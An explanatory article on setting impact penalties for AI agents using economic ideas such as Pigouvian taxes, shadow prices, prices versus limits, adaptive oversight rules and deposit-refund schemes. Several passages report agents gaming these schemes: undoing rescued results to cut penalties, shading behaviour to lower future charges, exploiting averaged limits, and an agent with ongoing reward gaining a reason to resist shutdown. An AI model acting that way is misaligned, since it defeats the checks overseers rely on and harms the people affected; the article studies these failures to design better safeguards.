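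Pigou's congestion example shows that the right price can be large even when each agent is negligible. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents it in the language of reinforcement learning. Drivers choose between a road that always takes 1 hour and a road that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road because it is never slower than the first, so each trip takes an hour. A planner would send half the drivers along each road, for an average of 0.75 hours. A toll equal to the delay that a driver causes others, which is also x, raises the combined time and toll on the second road to 2x. Drivers then split evenly, and each driver on the second road pays a toll equivalent to half an hour, though no single driver noticeably delays anyone else. According to the paper, a better learning algorithm would not close the gap between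 1 hour and 0.75, since the selfish drivers are already acting optimally given their rewards.

The same toll is less reliable when agents are few and large. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan et al., 2019) examines networks in which each user is a sizeable part of the traffic. In the worst cases, tolls set at marginal cost made traffic less efficient than no tolls. The nine courtyard robots avoid this problem because each faces a fixed price and has the same best choice whatever the others do. A fleet that has to choose between shared lifts and corridors might still face it.

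### Learning the tax

If the designer doesn't know the right charge, a program might find it by trial and error. The best-known attempt was first published in 2023 as a three-page paper, *Learning Optimal “Pigovian Tax” in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The full version, *LOPT*, appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

*LOPT* adds a tax planner, a learning agent that observes the whole environment and every other agent's actions. At each step, it sets a tax rate for each agent, as a share of that agent's reward, and distributes the revenue as allowances or saves some for later. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, minus a penalty for any gap between taxes and allowances. The other agents learn from their after-tax rewards while the planner learns what tax rates to set.

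The researchers tested LOPT in two games. In Escape Room, an agent gets a reward of 10 for going through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull levers, and each of those agents loses 1. Selfish agents wait for somebody else to pull. The best total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. (The paper lists these totals in the opposite order, but the game's rewards only add up this way.) LOPT reached the best total in both cases by taxing the agent that escaped and rewarding those that pulled. Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method failed completely.

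In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples stop growing unless somebody clears waste, and clearing it earns nothing. LOPT came close to the best total reward with two agents on small maps. In a sample five-agent game on an 18-by-25 map, one agent became a full-time cleaner on a large allowance, two combined cleaning with picking, and two picked apples and paid heavy taxes. The paper gives the Cleanup results as learning curves rather than numbers, so LOPT's advantage over other methods is hard to quantify.

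The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Its two theorems treat the other agents' behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, which is strange in a paper about agents that learn together. The formula for the "optimal" tax also isn't quite Pigou's. It charges an agent that departs from the best joint plan for the whole fall in total reward, and that total includes the agent's own reward. For the delivery robot, if the total also includes the residents' harm, the tax on x trips would be 18 minus the net benefit. The robot's own gain from a trip would then count twice, once in its reward and once as a reduction in its tax, so it would make eight trips instead of six. The trained planner may not repeat this error, because it learns from the total reward, not the formula.

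Learning a tax that maximises a known total is sound when the total is right. One check comes from the AI Economist, an earlier system that learns an income tax and whose two-level design LOPT draws on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learned schedule matched the best tax to within statistical noise in an economy simple enough for economists to calculate it. In richer simulations, high-skilled agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income over time.

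Work from 2026 has focused on planners that don't know what the agents want. The courtyard shows why that can be difficult. A designer who knows how harm rises with traffic, but not what the deliveries are worth, might start with a λ of 1. The robots then make 81 trips and the marginal harm is 9, so the designer raises λ to 9. The robots cut back to one trip each, the marginal harm falls to 1, and the designer returns λ to 1. This cycle can repeat forever. A designer who moves λ only halfway to the marginal harm each time reaches 5 in one step and stays there.

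*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) develops a rule for such adjustments, in which a planner changes one marginal incentive per agent and approaches the social optimum without learning the agents' private costs. The proof requires a social cost with a single lowest point and no flat stretches. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner estimates the agents' preferences while steering them. The planner varies the incentives slightly at random, observes the responses, and reduces the variation over time. The agents' behaviour converges to the social optimum, and the total loss from the planner's initial ignorance grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per period shrinks towards zero. These guarantees hold for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The value of the robot's deliveries is quadratic, but this is true of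 few real jobs.

Simple incentive schemes can help even when the incentives are not learned. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent on a line can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that removes pollution. Its own reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. With a fixed subsidy, the agent learned to take the detour early in each episode, and less pollution built up.

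A designer cannot use any of these methods to find a harm that is missing from the planner's objective. To include the residents of an apartment building, the designer would have to supply a figure for their losses, and if the harm is constant, as in the original example, that figure is already the right λ. Learning is more useful in the courtyard example, where the designer may know the harm but not how many trips are worth making.

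A charge also achieves little if the agents cannot respond to it. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) charged simulated agents for a share of the expected harm of their interactions and averaged the results over five runs. The interactions did not change, so the charge made the agents poorer without making the interactions safer. When the agents were charged for all of the expected harm, total welfare turned negative. Raising a separate transaction tax from zero to 30% sharply reduced welfare, while the interactions became very slightly more toxic.

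## Setting the penalty scale from a target

Pigou's rule requires a figure for the harm, and often nobody has one. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) thought this was the main problem with his tax, more than the technical objections other economists had raised. The harmful activities and the people they affect are too numerous to measure, and much of the harm is to health or to the appearance of a place, which is hard to express in money. The tax also has to match the damage at the best level of activity, which nobody has observed.

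They proposed that the authority choose an acceptable level of pollution and then raise the tax until pollution falls to that level. A designer can do the same with an impact penalty. Suppose the manager of the apartment building decides that the corridor can take at most six trips an hour. The designer sets λ to 2 and counts eight trips an hour, then raises it to 4, counts six, and stops. The designer only has to count trips and doesn't need to know what a trip is worth to the operator or what it costs the residents.

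The manager's limit is still a guess, and a bad guess reduces the net benefit. A limit of three trips leads to a λ of 7 and a net benefit of 13.50 dollars an hour instead of 18. Baumol and Oates admitted that their standards were somewhat arbitrary and recommended them only where welfare falls steeply as the activity grows over most of the relevant range, so that almost any substantial cut is an improvement. They suggested tightening any standard that proved unexpectedly cheap to meet.

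Once the manager has settled on six trips, the designer could forbid a seventh, but a price has an advantage when several agents share one limit. Suppose two robots work in the building. The first has the usual marginal value of 10 − x, and the second, whose parcels are less urgent, has a marginal value of 6 − x. Without a penalty, they would make sixteen trips in total, but the manager wants no more than eight.

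| Way of reaching eight trips | First robot | Second robot | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same quota for each | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Half of each robot's former trips | 5 | 3 | 51 |
| λ = 4 for both | 6 | 2 | 52 |

With the price, each robot stops when its next trip is worth 4 dollars, so moving a trip from one to the other cannot add value. Baumol and Oates proved that a uniform tax on firms likewise reaches a given standard at the lowest total cost. This holds even if the firms do not maximise profit, as long as they minimise the cost of whatever they produce. In one case that Baumol and Oates cite, uniform charges would have achieved a given water quality at about half the cost of direct controls.

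The proof assumes that each firm takes the tax as given, which may not hold for a capable agent. If the robot learns that λ rises after a busy hour and falls after a quiet one, it has a reason to make fewer trips now so that later trips incur a smaller penalty.

### λ as a shadow price

The value of λ at which the search stops is a Lagrange multiplier. This is a number that lets one replace a limit with a charge and still get the same answer. If V(x) is the value of x trips and k is the limit, the two problems are

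highest V(x), subject to x ≤ k

highest V(x) − λ × (x − k)

The limit k in the second line only adds a constant, so the robot behaves as it would under an ordinary impact penalty. The right λ is the rate at which loosening the limit slightly would add value. For the delivery robot, this is 10 − k dollars per trip. At a limit of six, the rate is 4 dollars per trip, so allowing another tenth of a trip would add about 40 cents. Economists call this rate a shadow price because the operator would be willing to pay it for a looser limit, although nobody actually does. With a limit of ten or more, the shadow price is zero, because the robot would stop at ten anyway.

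A shadow price measures what the limit costs the operator, not the harm to the residents. If every delivery doubled in value, Pigou's λ would stay at 4 and the robot would make eight trips, while the λ that enforces a limit of six would rise to 8 and the robot would still make six. The two values agree only when the limit is at the best level, so the manager can use the shadow price to check a guessed limit. A limit of three trips has a shadow price of 7 dollars, so it makes sense only if the residents would pay about 7 dollars to avoid another trip.

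Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer can use λ in this way to communicate constraints to an AI system. Conversely, a designer who copied λ from someone else's experiment has imposed some limit on the agent, and can find it by measuring the agent's impact.

In safe reinforcement learning, agents learn to earn reward while keeping some cost below a limit. The training algorithm searches for λ automatically, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation".

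The search can overshoot if each adjustment is too large, as when λ swung between 1 and 9 in the courtyard. The swings get worse if the robot needs time to learn, because λ keeps climbing while the robot is still adapting to the old value.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to λ's dependence on the sum of past excesses. They added a term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing, which improved results on a standard benchmark. These additions do not reliably help, though. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and the plain one, even after much tuning, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still describes both as sensitive to their settings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*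 (2026) identifies another source of instability. If the agent's behaviour stays fixed while the algorithm solves exactly for λ, the result is zero when the cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value when it is above. The paper adds a quadratic term to make λ respond gradually.

### When a limit beats a price

All these methods let the designer see what the agent does and correct λ. If the designer has to set a price or a limit in advance and can't change it later, the choice between them matters. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares the two. They differ because of what the designer doesn't know, since with full information there is normally a price that produces the same result as any given limit.

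Suppose the marginal value of a delivery is 10 + θ − x, where x is the number of trips and θ is +2 in busy hours and −2 in quiet ones, and the two kinds of hour are equally common. The robot can detect which kind of hour it is, but the designer has to choose one rule for both. If each trip costs the residents 4 dollars, the best price is 4 dollars and the best limit is six trips.

| Rule | Busy hour | Quiet hour | Average net benefit |
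|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 4 | 8 trips, net 32 | 4 trips, net 8 | 20 |
| Limit of six trips | 6 trips, net 30 | 6 trips, net 6 | 18 |

The price is better by 2 dollars an hour because the robot makes more trips when they are worth more, and each extra trip does no more harm than the last.

Now suppose the robot carries out the residents' rubbish on its way back. The residents want some trips but soon have enough, and the marginal harm at x trips is 4 + 3(x − 6) dollars. It is still 4 dollars at six trips but rises to 10 dollars at eight, while at four the residents would gain 2 dollars from another trip. The best price and the best limit haven't changed. The next table shows the effect of using the price instead of the limit.

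| Hour | Trips with λ = 4 | Change in value | Change in harm | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 8 | +10 | +14 | −4 |
| Quiet | 4 | −6 | −2 | −4 |

The limit is now better by 4 dollars an hour. Weitzman's general formula, in the terms of this example, is

advantage of the price = σ² × (v − h) / (2v²)

Here σ² is the variance of θ (4 in this example), v is how fast the marginal value falls with each trip (1), and h is how fast the marginal harm rises. The formula gives +2 when h is 0 and −4 when h is 3. The price does better than the limit when v is larger than h, and worse when h is larger. The formula is exact when marginal value and marginal harm are straight lines, as they are here, and approximate for other curves.

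Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes both rules worse by the same amount. It does affect the comparison when harm and value rise together. If a trip costs the residents 6 dollars in busy hours and 2 in quiet ones, six trips are best in both, so the limit gives the best result and the price does worse by 2 dollars an hour. A delivery robot might well face this pattern in December, when parcels are urgent and people are at home.

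Weitzman's formula also explains why no λ could reliably stop the robot with equally urgent deliveries at five trips. In that case v is zero, so the price's disadvantage is unbounded.

Harms with thresholds are the strongest case for limits. One example, from Weitzman, is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. In the apartment building, suppose each trip costs the residents 4 dollars, and more than six in an hour also wake a baby, which costs another 100. With λ at 4, the robot wakes her in every busy hour. A λ of 6 would prevent that. The robot would make six trips in busy hours and two in quiet ones, for an average net benefit of 18 dollars. A limit of six trips an hour does equally well on average. But the higher λ protects the baby only if the designer knows how busy the hours can get. In an hour with a θ of +3, the robot would make a seventh trip under the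 higher λ, whereas the limit would stop it at six whatever the deliveries were worth.

The best rule combines a λ of 4 with a limit of six trips. The robot then makes six trips in busy hours and four in quiet ones, for an average of 19 dollars. Weitzman notes that a two-tiered price could also fit such a case, but he leaves it aside because complicated instructions are costly to draw up and hard for producers to understand. That reason is weaker for an impact penalty because a program can easily follow a price that jumps after the sixth trip, though the designer still has to know where the threshold is.

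For a fleet, the advantage of a price over limits depends on whether the robots are busy at the same time. In the courtyard example with nine robots, the best single price was 5 and the best level was five trips each. Suppose each robot now has its own θ of +2 or −2. If their busy hours are unrelated, high and low traffic largely cancel across the fleet, and the price beats nine separate limits by 16 dollars an hour on average. If all nine are busy together, total traffic varies so much that the price has no advantage. Copies of one agent that respond to the same sale or news are closer to the second case.

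The robots could also trade trips under a total limit of 45. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, credits John Dales with first suggesting tradable permits, and Allen Kneese and Blair Bower with first suggesting uniform taxes. In the courtyard, tradable trips work exactly as well as the price, whether or not the busy hours coincide.

### An option that no price selects

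In a footnote, Weitzman adds that there may be some levels of output that no price will produce. This can happen when an agent chooses among a few distinct courses of action.

| Option | Impact | Task reward | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 4 | 10 | 10 − 4λ |
| Careless | 5 | 15 | 15 − 5λ |

The careful option beats the careless one only if the penalty scale λ is above 5, and it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 2.5. No λ meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses the careful option. It takes the careless option if λ is below 3 and does nothing if λ is above 3. A limit of 4 on impact rules out the careless option, and the agent then takes the careful one.

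On a graph of reward against impact, a straight line from doing nothing to the careless option passes through a reward of 12 at an impact of 4. The careful option has the same impact but earns only 10, so it lies below the line. With a constant price, the agent will never choose an option below such a line, whatever value the designer gives λ.

If harm really is proportional to impact, the careful option is never the best one. At 1 dollar of harm per unit, it produces a net benefit of 6 dollars, while the careless option produces 10. At 4 dollars, both are worse than doing nothing. So when harm is proportional to impact, it is not a fault in pricing that no price leads to the careful option, and a designer who wanted that option was mistaken.

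If the designer is sure that the careful option is best, the fifth unit of impact must do more than 5 dollars of harm, while the first four together do less than 10. In that case, the impact measure does not measure harm. For example, the first four units might be chairs that the agent moved and the fifth a vase that it broke. Counting the vase as 8 units instead of 1 raises the careless option's impact to 12, and any λ between about 0.63 and 2.50 then selects the careful option. The limit of 4 units selects it too, but partly by luck, since that limit would also stop an agent from moving a fifth chair.

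The pricing is at fault if the measure is right but the harm has a threshold. Suppose the measure counts crates in a corridor, and the fifth crate blocks the fire exit. The count is correct, but a constant charge per crate adds no more for the fifth crate than for the fourth. A constant charge is also unsuitable if a fire regulation sets the limit and the designer has no figure for the harm. In both cases, the designer should use a limit, or a charge that jumps after the fourth crate.

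A limit doesn't fix every bad measure of impact. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the toxic reaction releases less waste by weight than the harmless one, so any weight limit that permits the harmless reaction also permits the toxic one.

The limit also has to apply on each occasion. An agent that does nothing one day in five and is careless on the other four has an average impact of 4 and an average reward of 12. It meets an average limit of 4 and earns more than a careful agent. Learned multipliers usually enforce limits on average, and the averages can hide bad episodes. *Saute RL* instead adds information about the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, so that the limit applies to each episode. In a task with a simulated car, measured during training, two multiplier methods had average safety costs of about 14 and 17 an episode, and the costs at the 99th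 percentile were 83 and 64. With the per-episode limit, the average was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero, with similar scores on the task. (The figures come from the paper that proposed the method.)

Another way to make a limit hold locally is to learn a different λ for each state of the world. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, but the researchers found that an existing method for damping the swings of a single λ worked poorly with so many λs, so they had to develop a new method.

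It can be hard to tell whether no λ works or the designer hasn't tried the right one. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000. In one environment, every value reduced the agent's return by at least a quarter compared with no penalty. A λ below 0.3 might have done better, so the sweep doesn't prove that pricing fails in that environment.

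### Adjusting λ while the agent works

Weitzman's comparison ceases to matter if the designer can adjust the instrument continually and the agent responds at once. A deployed AI system comes closer to that than a factory does. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a rule for changing λ after every action:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the last action turned out to be, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With η and α both at 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and an action with no loss lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless actions reverse the increase from one bad action.

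At each step, the main agent scores the available actions by preference. Several other models, the overseers, score the same actions, and the deviation measure adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for a baseline action. As in AUP, differences in either direction count. The system then takes the action with the highest score after the penalty.

Overman and Bayati prove that, after t + 1 actions,

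average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

Here λ₀ is the starting value, and λ̄ is the value at which the penalty becomes high enough that the system always takes the baseline action. The bound holds because every loss above the target raises λ, so the total excess loss equals the total rise in λ divided by η. But λ can't rise far beyond λ̄, because there the system takes only baseline actions, which cause no loss, and λ falls again. The total excess is therefore limited, so it adds less to the average loss as the number of actions grows. If λ starts at 0, λ̄ is 1, and η and α are 0.1, the bound is 21% after 100 actions and 11.1% after 1,000.

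The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but it needs several assumptions:

- The baseline action causes no loss in any situation.
- The overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline at least slightly.
- The designer sees the exact loss after each action.
- λ starts no higher than λ̄ + η.

The second assumption affects both whether the rule works and how well. If the overseers barely notice a harmful action, λ has to rise very high to outweigh the agent's preference for it, and the agent causes losses in the meantime.

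Overman and Bayati tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that reward unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with its own concern, such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations the player could have avoided. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

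| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates are close to the targets, but they are less informative than the rewards. With an η of 0.1 and 100 steps, the average loss can exceed the target by at most a tenth of the final λ. In the first game, λ peaked at 0.82 on average under the strictest target, so the excess could not have been more than about 8 percentage points. The 15% target did not measurably reduce the player's reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but it reduced the reward by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*.

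The rule also relied on unusually good information in the experiment. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that played the games, counted the violations in every available action. Those counts determined both the baseline and the loss, so the 0% in the first row is true by construction. A designer with such a counter could have penalized violations directly, without overseers. A single action can also involve several avoidable violations, so the loss as the paper defines it can exceed 1, which the proof doesn't allow.

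A grid-world test compared the adaptive rule with a fixed λ. The agent had to cross a field without harming the animals in it, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. The adaptive rule earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed λ of 0.2, at nearly the same violation rate (about 23% of steps). Its violation rate also varied much less from run to run.

In sample runs of 70 steps, the adaptive agent did less harm in summer, 61 against 88, but more in winter, 55 against 19, and slightly more overall, 116 against 107. Overman and Bayati defend the added winter harm as the right trade because the agent explored far more of the field. But the loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so a step that harmed one counted as much as a step that harmed ten. A target for how often harm occurs therefore doesn't limit the total. Baumol and Oates's argument suggests that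 keeping λ constant all year would meet a yearly average with the least loss of task performance, if the penalty measured the same thing as the target. The two measured different things here, which may be why a changing λ did better.

The rule still can't make the agent choose an option that no value of λ selects. Suppose the agent with three options causes a loss of 1 when it is careless and none otherwise, and the target is 10%. λ settles around 3, where the agent is careless about one time in ten and does nothing the rest of the time. This meets the target with an average reward of 1.50, but the careful option would have earned 10 every time without any loss.

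The basic rule also has no floor, so λ can fall too far during long periods without losses. After 500 such actions, it has fallen by 5, and raising it by 5 again would take 56 full losses in a row. Once λ is negative, the agent earns a bonus for departing from the baseline. A floor at zero prevents the bonus and leaves the bound intact.

Delayed reports of harm slow the rule down without changing the long-run target, and random errors in the reports average out. But a consistent bias keeps the actual rate of harm away from the target. If residents complain about only half of the disturbances, a robot with a target of 10% can go on disturbing them 20% of the time.

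Overman and Bayati say that the rule is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for those. λ rises only after a loss, which is too late for some losses. Setting the target to zero doesn't help by itself. If λ starts at 0, has to reach 1 and rises by 0.1 with each full loss, the agent can cause ten full losses before λ is high enough. Starting λ near λ̄ avoids those initial losses, but with any target above zero, λ then drifts down until a loss occurs.

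Assuming that the baseline is harmless is also a strong assumption, as it was for the car on the highway. If the baseline action causes a loss 8% of the time and the target is 5%, λ can rise without limit. The system then takes the baseline action every time and keeps exceeding the target, even if a safer action is available.

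## Discouraging harmful offsetting and keeping useful repair

Even with a well-chosen λ, an agent can reduce its penalty by moving the world back towards the baseline after it has acted, which researchers call offsetting. Offsetting can help people, as when the delivery robot removes a crate it left in the corridor. But the robot could also take a parcel back from a customer's doorstep, because the parcel wouldn't be there an hour later if the robot had made no trips. The designer needs a penalty that encourages the robot to remove the crate but not to take back the parcel.

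### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for harmful offsetting in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a vase. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no reward for moving. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 0 means that the vase breaks and 1 means that the agent takes the vase off and leaves it alone.

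The researchers then tried eight penalties, which differed in their deviation measure, discount factor and treatment of gains. With the inaction baseline, five of them led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward of 50 and put the vase back to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized until the vase breaks.

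Two of the other three penalties were unreachability and relative reachability with γ at 1 and no penalty for gains. They don't penalize taking the vase off the belt, because that is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset. The third, an attainable-utility measure that penalized only losses, avoided offsetting some of the time. The researchers think this was probably because the learning had not converged. All eight penalties worked with the stepwise baseline. They also worked with the starting-state baseline, since the vase is intact at the start, but that baseline had already failed the sushi test.

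Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their version of the test. AUP with an inaction baseline rescued the vase and then put it back, as did relative reachability, while AUP with a stepwise baseline rescued it without putting it back. They compare this offsetting to building a car and immediately taking it apart.

### Rent and single charges

With the inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty at every step for each change it has made, for as long as the change lasts. Suppose the penalty for an intact vase is 3 per step and 18 steps remain after the agent rescues it.

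- Rescue the vase and keep it safe: 50 − 18 × 3 = −4
- Do nothing: 0
- Rescue the vase and put it back a step later: 50 − 3 = 47

Lowering λ doesn't help. With a penalty of 1 per step, the agent earns 32 if it keeps the vase safe and 49 if it puts the vase back. For any positive penalty rate, the total penalty is 18 times as large if the agent keeps the vase safe, so it always does better by putting the vase back.

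Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 3 when it takes the vase off the belt. It receives no further penalty if it then leaves the vase alone, so it ends up with 47. Putting the vase back would be a further change compared with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent would receive another penalty of 3 and has no reason to do it.

A measure that tracked harm would charge nothing for saving a vase, but with a cruder measure the timing of the charge matters.

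When a change really is harmful, rent has the advantage of giving the robot a reason to undo it. In the earlier example, the robot left a crate in the corridor during the first hour of a ten-hour shift, which cost the residents 2 dollars an hour. Suppose that at the start of the fourth hour, the robot could remove the crate by giving up 5 dollars' worth of deliveries. With rent, it would remove the crate, because that would save it 14 dollars over the remaining seven hours. If it had instead paid the full 20 dollars in the first hour, removing the crate would not reduce its bill, so it would leave the crate there. The residents would then bear 14 dollars of harm that the robot could have prevented for 5.

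### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) used a small example to show how a single charge discourages repair. An agent has to go from a house to a store, which requires opening the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline and an inaction rollout, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing more. By the next step, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The agent then receives no further penalty for walking away, and closing the door does not cancel the earlier penalty.

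Suppose the trip earns 20, the predicted damage costs 10 and closing the door costs 1.

- Leave the door open: 20 − 10 = 10
- Close the door: 20 − 10 − 1 = 9

The agent leaves the door open to save 1, and the vase breaks. If the agent were penalized only for actual damage, closing the door would earn it 19. AUP also penalizes gains, so it would subtract another 10 for saving the vase, leaving the agent with −1.

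Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline, though their earlier experiments had supported the stepwise one. The inaction baseline always compares the outcome with a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. In the conveyor belt example, the agent also has a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues criticise the rollout for assuming that the agent does nothing after its latest action. If an agent jumps, for example, the prediction cannot include its landing. They suggest that future penalties could use the agent's current policy instead. An agent that was going to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it. But once it was outside, the stepwise baseline would still give it no reason to close the door, and an agent that made a new choice at each step would save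 the 1 and walk away. The designer would have to check later whether the agent had carried out its plan.

### Deposits and refunds

Shops that sell drinks in returnable bottles encourage repair by charging a deposit and refunding it when the customer returns the empty bottle. The economist Peter Bohm analysed such arrangements in his 1981 book *Deposit-Refund Systems*. They suit any harm that somebody can later undo.

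In the door example, the penalty of 10 for the predicted damage becomes a deposit, which the agent gets back if it closes the door.

- Leave the door open: 20 − 10 = 10
- Close the door: 20 − 10 − 1 + 10 = 19

The reward for each choice now equals the trip's value minus the damage and the effort. The same arrangement works for the crate. The robot pays a 20-dollar deposit in the first hour and gets 14 dollars back when it removes the crate at the start of the fourth. The 6 dollars it doesn't get back equal the harm the crate did in three hours, which is also what the robot would have paid in rent.

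A deposit has two advantages over rent. First, it still works if the agent leaves early. Under rent, a robot that ended its shift after one hour would pay only 2 dollars for a crate that did 20 dollars of harm. Second, a deposit works when nobody can see the harm. Don Fullerton and Thomas Kinnaman (1995) considered households that might dump their rubbish illegally. A tax on dumping is useless if the authorities can't catch the dumpers, and a fee for rubbish collection makes dumping more attractive. Fullerton and Kinnaman proposed taxing everything households buy and giving a refund for whatever they recycle or hand in for proper disposal.

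A designer can use the same method if the robot might leave crates where no camera can see them. The robot pays 20 dollars for each crate it takes out of the depot and gets the money back when it returns the crate. It then has a reason to return any crate that takes less than 20 dollars of effort to bring back, and the designer only has to watch the depot door.

But the refund also brings back the problem with the vase on the belt. Suppose rescuing the vase deducts a deposit of 3 from the agent's reward, and returning the vase to the belt refunds it. The agent then earns 47 if it keeps the vase safe and the full 50 if it puts the vase back. Because the deposit applies to the intended result of the job, the refund rewards the agent for undoing that result.

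### Protecting the result of the job

The simplest remedy is to exempt the intended result from the penalty. Once the agent has moved the vase safely off the belt, the designer treats its new position as part of the baseline. Leaving it there then carries no penalty, while putting it back on the belt counts as new damage and carries a penalty of 3. The next table compares the rules, assuming that rent in the door example totals 10 if the vase breaks.

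| Rule | Keep the vase safe | Put it back | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | −4 | 47 | 10 | 19 |
| Single charge | 47 | 44 | 10 | 9 |
| Deposit and refund | 47 | 50 | 10 | 19 |
| Deposit and refund, result exempt | 50 | 47 | 10 | 19 |

Only the last rule gives the better choice a higher reward in both examples, but it requires a list of the results to exempt. Lindner and colleagues point out that a task usually has many consequences, which are often the reason for doing it, and that a designer can assign a reward to all of them only in simple tasks. Listing exemptions is difficult for the same reason. For example, if the owner puts flowers in the rescued vase, the flowers are also a difference from the world in which it broke.

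The designer could instead take back the task reward if the agent undoes the job. This doesn't work with a rent of 3 a step. Putting the vase back would earn 50 − 3 − 50 = −3 and keeping it safe would still earn −4, so the agent would do nothing. With a rent of 2, keeping the vase safe would earn 14, so the agent would do that. Taking back the reward stops the agent from undoing the job, but the agent will only do the job if the reward is more than the rent on its result. Taking back the reward works in both examples when combined with a deposit and refund of 3, since keeping the vase safe earns 47 and putting it back earns nothing.

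The designer also has to decide whose actions can make the agent lose its reward. If the robot loses its reward whenever a parcel leaves the doorstep, it has a reason to stop the customer from taking the parcel inside. If it loses the reward only when it removes the parcel itself, somebody has to track who moved it. Either way, the designer must keep watching after delivery, because once nobody is checking, the robot can take the parcel back without losing its reward.

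### Paying while the result lasts

Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and relying on the task reward to protect the result. They argue that a designer can't list everything an agent shouldn't do, but can reasonably be expected to say what the task is. The agent would then be rewarded in every state where the task is complete, instead of only at the moment of completion. In the vase example, the agent might earn 4 and lose 3 in rent for each step that the vase is off the belt. Keeping it off the belt for 18 steps would earn a net 18 × (4 − 3) = 18, while putting it back after one step would earn 1.

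Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing the job may also be high enough to make it ignore harm the finished job causes. Many tasks have no distinct goal state, and the agent instead earns rewards at various times, as the delivery robot does with each trip. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

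The third objection is the most serious. With ten steps left, the agent would lose 10 × (4 − 3) = 10 if it were shut down, so it would accept any smaller loss to stay on. If it instead received a single payment on completion and no rent, it would have nothing left to lose. The designer could pay the remaining 10 as a lump sum at shutdown to make the agent indifferent, but the agent would still resist if the sum were too small, and would try to get itself switched off if it were too large.

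### Tracing the consequences of the task

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The consequences of completing the task are the points that follow from the goal state. The penalty would stop the agent from interfering with these consequences but let it offset all other effects.

This gives the right answer in both examples. On the conveyor belt, the goal is to get the vase off the belt. The vase survives as a result, so the agent should not undo that. In the other example, the goal is to be at the store, and opening the door is a step toward that. The vase breaks because the door is open, not because the agent reaches the store, so the agent should get a refund for closing the door.

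The proposal doesn't work as well when the finished job itself does harm. Suppose the robot leaves a parcel on the right doorstep, where it blocks a neighbour's wheelchair. The obstruction is a consequence of the delivery, so a rule that protected every consequence would stop the robot from moving the parcel aside. Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding the robot for as long as the result lasts, because states after completion can have side effects, and the same objection applies here. The designer has to distinguish the consequences people wanted from those that merely followed, because a causal graph doesn't contain that information. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to tasks without a distinct goal state, and they consider offsetting unsolved.

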